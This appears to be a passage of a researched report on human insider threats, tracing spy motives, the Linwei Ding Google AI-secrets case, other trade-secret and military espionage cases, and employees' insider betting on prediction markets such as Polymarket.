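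All three men fit that last finding, which matters to employers because screening at hiring cannot detect an intention that does not yet exist. The other findings are less certain. Like the database, the study covers only spies who were caught, and of those, only the ones willing to talk. It had no comparison group of people with similar jobs and troubles who had never sold anything, so it cannot show whether feeling special and underrated is more common among spies than among their colleagues. The interviews also took place long after the decisions, and Ames's bewilderment about June 1985 shows that a spy may understand his own decision poorly.

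In *True Psychology of the Insider Spy* (2010), the psychiatrist David Charney argued that the main cause is an unbearable sense of personal failure, measured against standards that may be entirely private. On this view, spying offers relief because someone important finally values what the person has to give, and the money is partly a sign of that. His account also explains why spies he interviewed who were bitter towards their own agency often still thought of themselves as patriots.

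The idea helps explain parts of the three stories. Ames was in his forties with, as he put it, no property to speak of, and Hanssen had grown up with a father who emotionally abused him. But Charney's evidence is a small number of long conversations with convicted men, including Hanssen, Earl Pitts and Brian Regan. The theory is also very hard to disprove. Hanssen's career appeared to be progressing normally in 1979 and 1985, and Ames was getting good reviews when he first went to the embassy. But if the failure can be private, outward success doesn't count against the theory, and almost anyone could qualify.

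In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2015, Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers shifted the emphasis from motive to sequence, describing a path with four steps. It starts with a personal predisposition, such as a drinking problem or a history of breaking rules. Stress follows, perhaps from a divorce, a debt or a missed promotion. The person then behaves in ways that worry other people. Finally, the organisation ignores the behaviour or reacts in a way that makes things worse. The risk of a hostile act rises as these steps accumulate.

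CIA officer Aldrich Ames drank and broke security rules for years, once leaving a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train. He then went through a divorce and fell into debt, and his managers kept his lapses off the record. The CIA made the opposite mistake with another officer, Edward Lee Howard. In 1983 it abruptly dismissed him after he made damaging admissions in a polygraph test, although it had already briefed him on operations in Moscow. He grew more bitter over the following year and took revenge by selling details of those operations to the KGB.

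Hanssen fits less well. His carelessness and the FBI's indifference to it match the later steps, but the inspectors found no particular stress before his first approach in 1979. They judged that the flaws he brought into the bureau probably mattered more than anything that happened to him there.

The path also shares a weakness with the earlier accounts, because researchers built it by looking back from people who had done harm. Many employees drink too much, get divorced and annoy their colleagues without betraying anyone. Wilder (2017), in *Why Spy Now?*, makes this point about her own similar model, which combines a vulnerable personality, a crisis and an opportunity. She notes that most people have some of the traits psychologists find in spies, such as narcissism and immaturity. Some crises, such as silent rage over an old slight, are also invisible to others.

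The critical path is therefore unproven as a way of predicting who will spy. It is more useful as a practical guide for employers, who can do little about a person's character or marriage but control the last step, their own response to warning signs. Official investigators criticised that response in both the Ames and Hanssen cases, where someone had reported suspicious money years before the arrest.

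### Need, greed and grievance

Employees who sell secrets for money can be motivated by need, greed or grievance. Those in need owe more than they can pay. Greedy employees can cover their bills but want more. Aggrieved employees want compensation for a wrong, and they may care less about the amount than about who bears the loss.

One person can have several motives, in turn or at once. Ames began with something close to need, and his initial request roughly matched his debts. Within two months his motive was greed, and seven years later he was in need again because his spending had grown to use up a fortune. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, acted out of both need and grievance, because he blamed the bureau for the financial strain of a posting to New York.

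Research on ordinary workplace crime supports this. The sociologist Donald Cressey interviewed imprisoned embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953) and concluded that they had typically started with a financial problem they felt unable to tell anyone about. The shame mattered as much as the amount, because someone who can admit to a problem may find a legal way to solve it. Roughly every two years since the 1990s, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners has surveyed its members about frauds they investigated. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, about four in ten offenders had been living beyond their means and about a quarter had known financial difficulties. Visible overspending was thus a more common warning sign than visible hardship, though some of the money spent was presumably stolen. Like the research on spies, the survey does not measure how many honest employees live beyond their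 means.

### Does high pay protect?

There is a good argument that high pay deters employees from selling secrets. Suppose a researcher at an AI developer would lose $10 million in shares if caught, and ignore every other deterrent. With a 5 per cent chance of getting caught and a 50 per cent chance of collecting the money, an offer has to exceed $1 million to be worthwhile. Almost no spy in the Defense Department's payment data received that much. High pay should also prevent the sort of debt that first led Ames to go to the embassy. He owed less than a year's salary, and a loan from his employer could have covered it.

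This protection shrinks, however, once an employee has cashed in the shares or if their value collapses. If the researcher's $10 million fell by 80 per cent, the offer needed to break even would drop from $1 million to $200,000. The researcher might also then need money, especially after borrowing against the shares or buying a house counting on their value. After the technology crash of 2000, some American employees owed tax on share options whose value had disappeared. Pay in shares therefore protects best when a company is doing well, and the protection can fail for many employees at once.

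Hanssen's debts in 1999 show another limit of higher pay. He earned nearly as much as the FBI could pay him and still spent more than his salary. A higher income also makes it easier to borrow, and gambling can exhaust almost any salary. Wilder warns that the internet makes gambling easily available to people who cannot control it, and that some intelligence services deepen a target's gambling debts so they can offer spying as the way out.

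Grievance depends on comparison, so a large salary may not prevent it if a colleague's is much larger. For *Inequality at Work* (2012), the economists David Card, Alexandre Mas and colleagues told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed everyone's pay. Those paid less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for another job, while those above it were no happier than before. Being dissatisfied or looking for another job is very different from theft, but pay gaps are far wider at AI developers than at a university. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An engineer on $1 million a year who thinks a better-rewarded colleague took the credit could feel cheated, much as Hoffman did.

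No study has followed highly paid and modestly paid employees with the same access to see which group sells more secrets. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets. His case shows that a good salary does not stop everyone, but individual cases cannot show how many people it deters. High pay probably prevents most small sales driven by need, is less effective against a very large offer, and does little to stop someone who wants revenge.

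Equity also protects only the people who receive it. A developer's insiders include contractors, support staff and suppliers' employees, who may have valuable access but hold no shares. Their finances may look more like Walker's in 1967 than a senior researcher's, and a payment in the tens of thousands of dollars could equal a year's wages.

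## How do foreign governments and companies pay for technology secrets?

Google engineer Linwei Ding stood to gain a career in China, first in a senior job at one company and then as the founder of another. He had no handler leaving him cash, as the KGB did for Ames and Hanssen. Several other engineers who took technology secrets expected a reward like Ding's, while soldiers and sailors who sell information still tend to get modest sums of money. The form of payment also affects the punishment, because a job at a foreign company is weaker evidence of helping a foreign government than cash from its intelligence service.

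### The Economic Espionage Act

American prosecutors usually charge the theft of technology under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two offences. For economic espionage, they must show that the thief meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent it controls. Theft of trade secrets needs no foreign connection, but prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and meant or knew that the theft would harm the owner.

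Each count of economic espionage carries a maximum of 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, compared with 10 years and $250,000 for trade secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum prison terms, so a person can be convicted even if no buyer paid for or received the secret. The maximums are a poor guide to actual sentences because judges start from guidelines that depend heavily on the estimated loss, and they usually let sentences for several counts run at the same time.

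### Linwei Ding's job offer

The Wire China, a news magazine that covers Chinese business, has published a detailed account of the evidence at Ding's trial. Ding moved from China to California at 23, took a master's degree and worked for two chip-design companies before Google hired him in 2019. By the summer of 2020 he had a young child, was close to getting permanent residence and was working on some of Google's most important technology. That August he began exchanging messages with a recruiter in China.

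Over the next year and a half the recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies about ordinary jobs, with little success. One, Meituan, thought he had too little experience with graphics chips. Another worried that Google's systems were so specialized that its engineers might struggle elsewhere.

In April 2022 the recruiter introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that had recently received an investment from the payments company Ant Group. Yuan was looking for a chief technology officer. They spoke in May, and on 21 May Ding began uploading confidential Google files to a personal account. In June Yuan offered him the job at 100,000 yuan a month, with an annual bonus and shares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the salary as about $14,800 a month, which is roughly $178,000 a year. Many Google engineers earn more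 than that, so the title and shares probably attracted him more than the salary did.

By the spring of 2023 Ding had uploaded more than 1,000 files. They described the chips that Google designs for AI, its systems built on graphics chips, a specialised network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors identified 105 trade secrets among some 14,000 pages. The files contained know-how for building and running the machines that train large models, and the charges did not concern any model's weights.

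In August 2022 Yuan sent Ding a message about Google's internal website and asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about it. Ding preferred to wait until he was in Beijing. When Yuan asked whether the material was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that a person's knowledge was no longer confidential after they left the job. He was roughly right about general skills, but a trade secret remains one even if someone has memorized it.

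Ding spent five months in China from October 2022, while still employed by Google. After ChatGPT's release that November, he and Yuan planned a computing platform for training large models and hired consultants to help raise $5 million to $8 million. They met three well-known investment firms in April 2023, and none invested. One firm, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail on how the system would work. Ding's uploads continued until early May, by which time he had left Rongshu.

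### His own company

He then started his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) dates its start to 2022, while prosecutors alleged that he had founded it by the end of May 2023, and The Wire China dates its legal incorporation to that October. On 30 May 2023 he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that runs a training programme for new companies. Prosecutors said that his application included a video of Google technology that he passed off as his own and a reference from a Google vice-president who had never met him.

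MiraclePlus accepted Ding, and in November 2023 he signed an agreement giving it 7 per cent of his company. Its standard terms were $300,000 for that share, which would value the whole company at about $4.3 million. If Ding owned the rest, his stake was worth nearly $4 million on paper, while a typical paid spy in the Defense Department's database received a few tens of thousands of dollars. But the $300,000 was for the company to spend, and most start-ups never earn their founders anything close to their paper value.

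Ding told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan, then about $1.4 million, and provide computing power if the MiraclePlus head took part too. His list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputer maker and a research institute under a Chinese ministry. On 24 November he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. In his slides, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips, and said that Zhisuan would copy and improve Google's platform.

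The defence argued that Ding had copied notes for his own reference and separately started a business, as many engineers in Silicon Valley do. Prosecutors produced no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them. A defence expert thought it very unlikely that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. Ding's lawyers also questioned how secret the files were, since more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. One of his lawyers told the jury that for months Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

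This argument failed because the law punishes taking a secret with the required intent, whether or not the thief uses it. But nobody has shown that the files helped Zhisuan or any other Chinese company. Ding evidently sold investors his reputation as a Google engineer who could do it again.

### How Google found out

In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had moved 66 files to a personal account. An investigator questioned him by video call on 8 December, apparently unaware that he was in China to seek investment. Ding denied having another job or looking for one, and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google material he held. The investigator closed the case without discovering the thousands of pages that Ding had copied earlier.

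Ding resigned on 26 December. About two days later, someone outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Nobody has publicly identified the person. Google cut off his access, searched its records and found the earlier uploads. It also learned that he had arranged for its building records to show him at work in California while he was in China. Google passed the case to the FBI, whose agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing.

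The tip came from publicity that Ding could hardly have avoided, because a founder has to tell investors what makes the company special, while someone who sells a file to an intelligence service can keep quiet. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding had been unusually open, even advertising Google's software in China. A more discreet employee who accepted a job and kept out of the news might have escaped notice.

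### The verdict and the sentence

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, seven counts were for economic espionage and seven for theft of trade secrets, with one of each for every category of secret.

The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. Judge Vince Chhabria had earlier rejected Ding's argument that the charge required a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, and Courthouse News quotes him as saying the law has no such requirement. Prosecutors still had to prove what Ding intended when he took the files, and the dates made this difficult. They had told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their main evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese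 state bodies came from autumn 2023.

At a hearing, Judge Chhabria found it very hard to infer Ding's intentions in April from what he did in September or October (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). Prosecutors replied that a reasonable jury could trace the plan back to May 2022. They also pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when his dealings with state bodies were well under way. Chhabria answered that they had not presented that download to the jury as a theft. On 20 August he threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. He upheld the other seven counts, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft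 Trial*).

Twelve days later Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000, and either is a small fraction of the maximum. Being sentenced to less than a year may matter more to Ding than the fine, because US immigration law generally treats a theft offence with a sentence of a year or longer as an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation much harder to fight.

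The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that the country's progress in AI has anything to do with stolen secrets. The sanctions are unusual because they reach the investor, which prosecutions of employees seldom do.

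### Talent programmes

Around early December 2023, before he resigned, Ding applied to a talent programme run by a district of Shanghai, promising to help China build computing infrastructure of an international standard. Such programmes offer researchers working abroad a salary, research money, laboratory space or other support in return for bringing their knowledge to China. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008, and Chinese cities and provinces run many of their own.

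Applying to a talent program is not a crime, and most applicants have stolen nothing. Many governments pay to attract scientists, and a researcher may reasonably want to run a laboratory near family. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied the branch of the Thousand Talents Plan for young scientists. Those who accepted offers were good researchers but generally not the very best, and those who declined tended to have stronger records. After moving, the recruits published more papers as senior author than comparable scientists who stayed abroad, largely because they had more money and bigger teams. Independence attracted them as much as salary did, and Ding was looking for something similar.

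Talent programmes become dangerous when an applicant has little to offer except an employer's secrets. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California who worked on sensors for detecting missile launches, applied repeatedly to Chinese talent programmes between about 2014 and 2022. He admitted stealing trade secrets from an employer, some of them after he had accepted a job with one of its main competitors. The judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. His prison term was almost four times Ding's for the same type of offence, although Gong's secrets were more sensitive because of their military use.

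Xiaoqing Zheng, a turbine engineer at General Electric whom China's Thousand Talents Plan selected in 2012, ran a business there alongside his job. A jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and he received two years in prison. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict. Prosecutors can win an espionage conviction when the reward is a business, if they can show that the insider expected, early enough in the scheme, that a foreign state would benefit. Because conspiracy concerns an agreement, prosecutors in this case also had less need to match an intention to each act of copying.

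An American employer can learn that someone has applied to a talent programme only if the applicant discloses it or somebody else reports it. Using Chinese birth as a proxy for that information would be unfair and would not work well. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative brought cases against academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed. Rights groups criticised the initiative, and the Biden administration ended it.

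### Sinovel buys source code

The case of Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, was much closer to an ordinary purchase. Sinovel was the largest customer of American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company that sold it the electronics and software for controlling turbines. In 2011 Sinovel owed more than $100 million for past deliveries and had contracts to buy more than $700 million of further equipment. It could avoid paying much of that if it had the software's source code, the human-readable form of a program that lets its owner change and copy it.

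Sinovel employees approached Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary who had access to the code. They offered him a contract reportedly worth about $1.7 million over several years, and he secretly copied the software and gave it to them. Although the payment took the form of employment, Sinovel was buying a particular program that it meant to install at once, whereas Ding's prospective employer was hiring him to build something new.

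American Superconductor discovered the theft when its engineers found an unreleased version of its software running on a Sinovel turbine in China. By then Sinovel had stopped accepting deliveries. American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in stock market value and cut almost 700 jobs, more than half of its workforce. The stolen code made it easier for Sinovel to stop doing business with the company, but the theft caused only part of the damage. American Superconductor had depended on Sinovel for most of its revenue, and Sinovel had refused to pay.

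An Austrian court sentenced Karabasevic in 2011 to a year in prison and ordered him to pay €200,000 in damages. In January 2018 an American jury convicted Sinovel of theft of trade secrets, conspiracy and wire fraud. The company was not charged with economic espionage. The judge found that the loss exceeded $550 million and fined Sinovel $1.5 million, and the company agreed to pay American Superconductor $57.5 million in a settlement. The fine and settlement together came to about a tenth of the loss, so the purchase may have been profitable for Sinovel even after it was caught.

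American courts often cannot punish a foreign buyer. In the 2000s Walter Liew, a consultant in California, sold the chemical company DuPont's secrets for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and paper, to companies in China's Pangang steel group. He had obtained some of the secrets from former DuPont engineers, and his contracts brought in more than $20 million. A court sentenced Liew to 15 years in 2014. The Justice Department dropped the related case against the Chinese companies in July 2026, a few days into the trial, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*.

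### A job at a rival

Insiders can also be paid for secrets by joining a domestic competitor, which is probably the most common temptation at AI developers in California. Anthony Levandowski helped lead Google's self-driving car project, for which Google paid him about $120 million. He took internal files shortly before leaving in January 2016 to start a company called Otto, and within months Uber agreed to buy it for shares then worth about $680 million. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and $756,499 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any prison time. His case weakens the idea that high pay protects a company, since he was already one of the best-paid engineers in the world.

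In August 2025 xAI, the maker of the Grok models, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. It alleged that in July he sold about $7 million of his xAI shares, copied confidential files about the company's AI technology and, a few days later, resigned to take a job at OpenAI. xAI claimed that the files could save a competitor large sums in research. It did not allege that anyone had paid Li for them separately from the new job.

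In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI tried to recover its material. xAI then separately sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 Lin dismissed that complaint because xAI had not plausibly accused OpenAI itself of wrongdoing, but she allowed xAI to try again. The accusations against Li come from xAI's own complaint and have not been tested at trial.

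If xAI is right about the share sale, the order of events fits the earlier argument that pay in shares protects less once an employee has sold them. But many honest employees also sell shares before they leave, so a sale is a weak warning by itself. xAI was suspicious of the combination of a sale, copying and a resignation within a short time.

### The Iran indictment

Prosecutors do not always allege a payment. In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers in San Jose: Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali. The sisters had worked at Google, and Khosravi at another company that designs processors for mobile devices. Prosecutors allege that the three took trade secrets about processor security and cryptography from Google and other companies, shared them with each other and sent confidential data to Iran and elsewhere.

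According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She allegedly signed a statement denying that she had shared anything outside Google. Prosecutors say the couple kept viewing Google secrets stored on their own devices and took more material from Khosravi's employer before travelling to Iran that December. The defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

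Prosecutors named no buyer in the announcement and mentioned no payment or job offer in Iran. The charges are conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction, not economic espionage, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the defendants benefited Iran's government or intended to. The US attorney spoke in general terms about people who steal technology for "improper gain" or to help hostile countries. Based on what prosecutors have announced, the motive could be money, loyalty, professional advantage or something else, so it would be wrong to count this as a sale.

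### Soldiers and sailors

The payments are clearer in recent military cases. In February 2022, a Chinese intelligence officer posing as a naval enthusiast contacted Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor on the amphibious assault ship USS Essex, on social media. Over about 18 months, Wei sent the officer photographs, information about ships and dozens of technical manuals, and received more than $12,000. A jury convicted him of espionage and other crimes in August 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison in January 2026.

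The handlers of other servicemen used similar methods. Wenheng Zhao, a sailor at a base in California, took at least $14,866 from someone who claimed to be a maritime economic researcher, and was sentenced to 27 months in prison. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, met his handler through a freelance work site. The handler, who claimed to represent a consulting firm in Hong Kong, first paid him $200 for a document about lessons from the war in Ukraine. Schultz had earned about $42,000 by the time of his arrest, and was sentenced to seven years. A small first job like this looks like consulting and gives the buyer an early idea of how far the seller will go.

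A soldier may also be able to sell secrets through a former soldier, without ever meeting a foreign intelligence officer. In March 2025 prosecutors charged two serving US soldiers, Li Tian and Jian Zhao, and a former soldier, Ruoyu Duan. Duan allegedly acted as a middleman, paying Tian for sensitive information about Army vehicles and other equipment that he could resell. Zhao allegedly received at least $15,000 for selling material to people in China, including stolen government hard drives, some marked secret or top secret.

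An insider who sells through a middleman gets only part of what the final buyer pays, which may help explain the low prices. The insider also may not know who the final buyer is, which makes it easier to pretend that the harm is small. Liew acted like a middleman in the DuPont case, keeping much of the money while former employees supplied the knowledge.

### Price, timing and the first approach

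| Insider | Reward received or expected | Who made the approach | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Job at 100,000 yuan a month, then his own start-up | A recruiter introduced him to his future employer | A year less a day, under appeal |
| Karabasevic, American Superconductor | Contract reportedly worth $1.7 million | Sinovel | One year, in Austria |
| Levandowski, Google | Start-up that Uber bought for about $680 million in shares | He founded it himself | 18 months, then a pardon |
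| Wei, US Navy | More than $12,000 | Chinese intelligence officer | 200 months |
| Schultz, US Army | About $42,000 | A man posing as a consultant | 84 months |

The price in these cases has little to do with what the secret was worth to its owner. Sinovel reportedly offered Karabasevic about 0.3 per cent of the loss that the American judge later found. A buyer only has to offer enough to persuade one person, who often has few alternatives and no good way to prove what the material is worth. Punishment is not proportional to the price either. Wei earned the least but received by far the longest sentence, because the law treats helping a foreign state with defence information much more seriously than taking a company's secrets to a new employer.

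A career can be worth far more than these cash payments, but it is less certain. If Ding had expected a 10 per cent chance of ever cashing in a $4 million stake, its expected value would have been $400,000, well above what almost all known spies received and well below what a senior AI researcher might lose in shares. A job may also lower the personal cost of betrayal (m), since the insider can think of it as a change of employer. Ding told FBI agents that he had taken notes "only for my career", but the judge kept that interview out of the trial because the agents had not read him his rights.

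Insiders tend to copy files around the time of a job offer or resignation. Ding began in the month he first spoke to Yuan, xAI alleges that Li copied files days before he quit, and Levandowski also took files shortly before leaving. Most of the reward comes after they leave, so a check of Ding's bank account in 2022 might have found nothing like the cash deposits that exposed Ames. Ding spent an unusually long time preparing to leave, about 19 months, which gave Google many opportunities to ask about his outside work.

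Walker, Ames and Hanssen each approached the Soviets, but in most of the recent cases the buyer or a go-between approached the insider. The evidence is too thin to call this a lasting change, since it leaves out volunteers who were never discovered. But it is now easy to contact a stranger with technical knowledge, and the contact can look like normal business. In 2017 a Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu, arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at a university in Nanjing for $3,500 plus expenses. The engineer later cooperated with the FBI, and an American court sentenced Xu to 20 years. In Ding's case the recruiter asked for a CV, and the first recorded request for Google's internal knowledge came two months after the job offer.

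## Can employees profit by betting or trading on what they know?

An employee can profit by betting on an employer's plans without taking code or model weights out of the company. The employee needs only a stranger to take the other side of the bet, whereas Ding needed investors, Karabasevic needed Sinovel and the sailors needed handlers.

### How a contract pays

A typical contract on Polymarket, a well-known prediction market, is a bet on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company will release a product by the end of the month. A "yes" contract pays $1 if it does and nothing otherwise. The price moves between zero and $1 as people buy and sell, so traders read a price of 60 cents as a 60 per cent chance. Someone who stakes S dollars at a price of c dollars gets S/c contracts, which pay S/c dollars in total if the event happens. The profit before fees is S/c − S, or (1 − c)/c times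 the stake.

Press reports described a Polymarket user who bet about $40,000 on the launch of OpenAI's web browser, which came out in October 2025. The user collected about $48,000, a profit of about 20 per cent. Each winning contract pays $1, so the user paid about 83 cents per contract, which means other traders already expected the launch. At 10 cents per contract, the same bet would have paid out $400,000.

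Someone who thinks the chance is 83 per cent should expect to break even at that price, since 0.83 × $48,000 is about $40,000. A person who knows the launch date makes the $8,000 with little risk, though companies sometimes postpone launches at the last minute. An insider who learns of a postponement can also profit by buying "no" contracts.

Product launches suit this kind of betting. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5 per cent of documented insider cases on prediction markets involved contracts on whether something will happen by a given date. How much an insider can make depends on how many people want to bet. Each seller offers a limited number of contracts at a given price, so a large purchase raises the price and leaves less profit on each later contract.

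### A dismissal at OpenAI and 77 suspicious positions

In February 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, had told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI did not name the employee or say what the bets were about, how much they made or how the company found out. No prosecutor has publicly brought charges over the bets.

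*Wired* also published an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, of bets on OpenAI since March 2023. It flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades, based on criteria such as the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. Some of these positions concerned the releases of the video generator Sora, GPT-5 and OpenAI's browser. In the 40 hours before the browser launch, 13 accounts that had never traded before bet a total of about $309,000 on the correct outcome. In November 2023, two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never bet again.

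These patterns are suspicious, but they don't show that 60 insiders were betting. The method identifies accounts that behave as an insider might, but some outsiders behave the same way. A newcomer who reads a rumour about a launch may open an account, make one large bet and leave. Enthusiasts find signs of unreleased products in the code of public apps, and journalists and business partners often know a date in advance. One person can also control several accounts, so 13 accounts may have belonged to far fewer than 13 people.

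Unusual Whales had no list of known insiders to check its results against, so nobody can say what share of the 77 positions came from employees. The analysis would also miss any insider whose account looked ordinary. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its data can find secret trading. Its analysis is best used as a list of leads, which OpenAI could compare with its own records of who knew each date.

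### The Google engineer

Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who lived in Switzerland, is the first employee of a listed company whom US prosecutors have charged with insider trading on a prediction market. They unsealed the complaint on 27 May 2026. He allegedly traded on Google's unpublished list of the people its users searched for most in 2025. Google publishes such a list every December, and Polymarket offered contracts on who would be on it.

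According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Spagnuolo could see the data in an internal tool with a "Google Confidential" banner. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025 he allegedly staked $2,754,092 through an account called AlphaRaccoon and made a profit of about $1.2 million. Many of the bets were against famous people coming first, including hundreds of thousands of dollars staked against Pope Leo XIV and Donald Trump, Fortune (2026) reports. Fortune adds that he backed the singer d4vd when d4vd's market odds were near zero.

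People online noticed the account before prosecutors announced anything, and began to speculate that AlphaRaccoon worked at Google. They could see its trades because Polymarket records them on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. The username then disappeared from the account, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). Some of those people also said that the account had earlier won about $150,000 by betting on the release date of Google's Gemini 3 model. If so, the same person may have bet on an AI developer's launch plans, but the charges the Justice Department announced concern the search rankings.

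The law firm Debevoise notes that the complaint relies heavily on the order of events, with Spagnuolo looking up the data and the account trading soon afterwards. The public ledger shows what an account did and when, and the employer's logs show who looked at the information and when, so an investigator needs both to link the trades to an employee.

Spagnuolo faces up to 50 years in prison on three charges, though sentences are usually far below the maximum. He did not enter a plea at his first hearing, and the court released him on a $2.25 million bond, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). On 2 September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

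### The soldier

Prosecutors allege that Gannon Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army Special Forces, helped to plan and carry out the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement covering the mission on 8 December. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that he allegedly opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and placed 13 bets over the following week. He allegedly staked $33,934 on questions such as whether Maduro would be out of power by the end of January, and *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) gives the profit in the charges as $409,881.

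Van Dyke pleaded not guilty to five charges, and jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026. Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026) reports that his lawyers have not conceded that he made the trades and argue that the information was publicly available anyway. Polymarket says it flagged the trading to the authorities.

The reported stakes and profits give a rough average price for each set of bets.

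| Bets on | Staked | Profit | Profit as a share of the stake | Implied average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's browser launch | About $40,000 | About $8,000 | 20% | 83 cents |
| Google's search rankings | $2,754,092 | About $1.2 million | 44% | 70 cents |
| Maduro's removal and US action in Venezuela | $33,934 | $409,881 | 1,208% | 8 cents |

The soldier made by far the highest return because hardly anyone expected the raid. AI developers often hint at a launch for weeks, so the price has usually risen before an employee bets. A typical launch bet should therefore earn much less per dollar than the soldier's did. Bets on events that outsiders don't expect, such as the sudden departure of a chief executive, would earn more.

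### Bet or swap?

The United States has no specific offence of insider betting, so prosecutors rely on older laws. The most important is the Commodity Exchange Act, which regulates futures and similar contracts. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces it and has brought civil cases against both men. A CFTC rule prohibits trading on material non-public information in breach of a duty to its owner. A farmer can sell wheat futures knowing that the farm's harvest is poor, because that knowledge is the farmer's own, but an employee who trades on an employer's secrets is misusing information that belongs to the employer.

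The rule applies only to contracts that fall under the Act, and prosecutors say these do because they are "swaps". The definition of a swap includes a contract that pays according to an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence", which, read broadly, could cover almost any event. Van Dyke's lawyer Daniela Manzi told the court in October that his trades were "gambling, not hedging" and that a swap needs a direct connection to an economic outcome. Judge Margaret Garnett asked her to consider Venezuela's oil wealth, according to Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*. The judge saw the alleged crime mainly as an official's use of secret information, with the swap only part of it.

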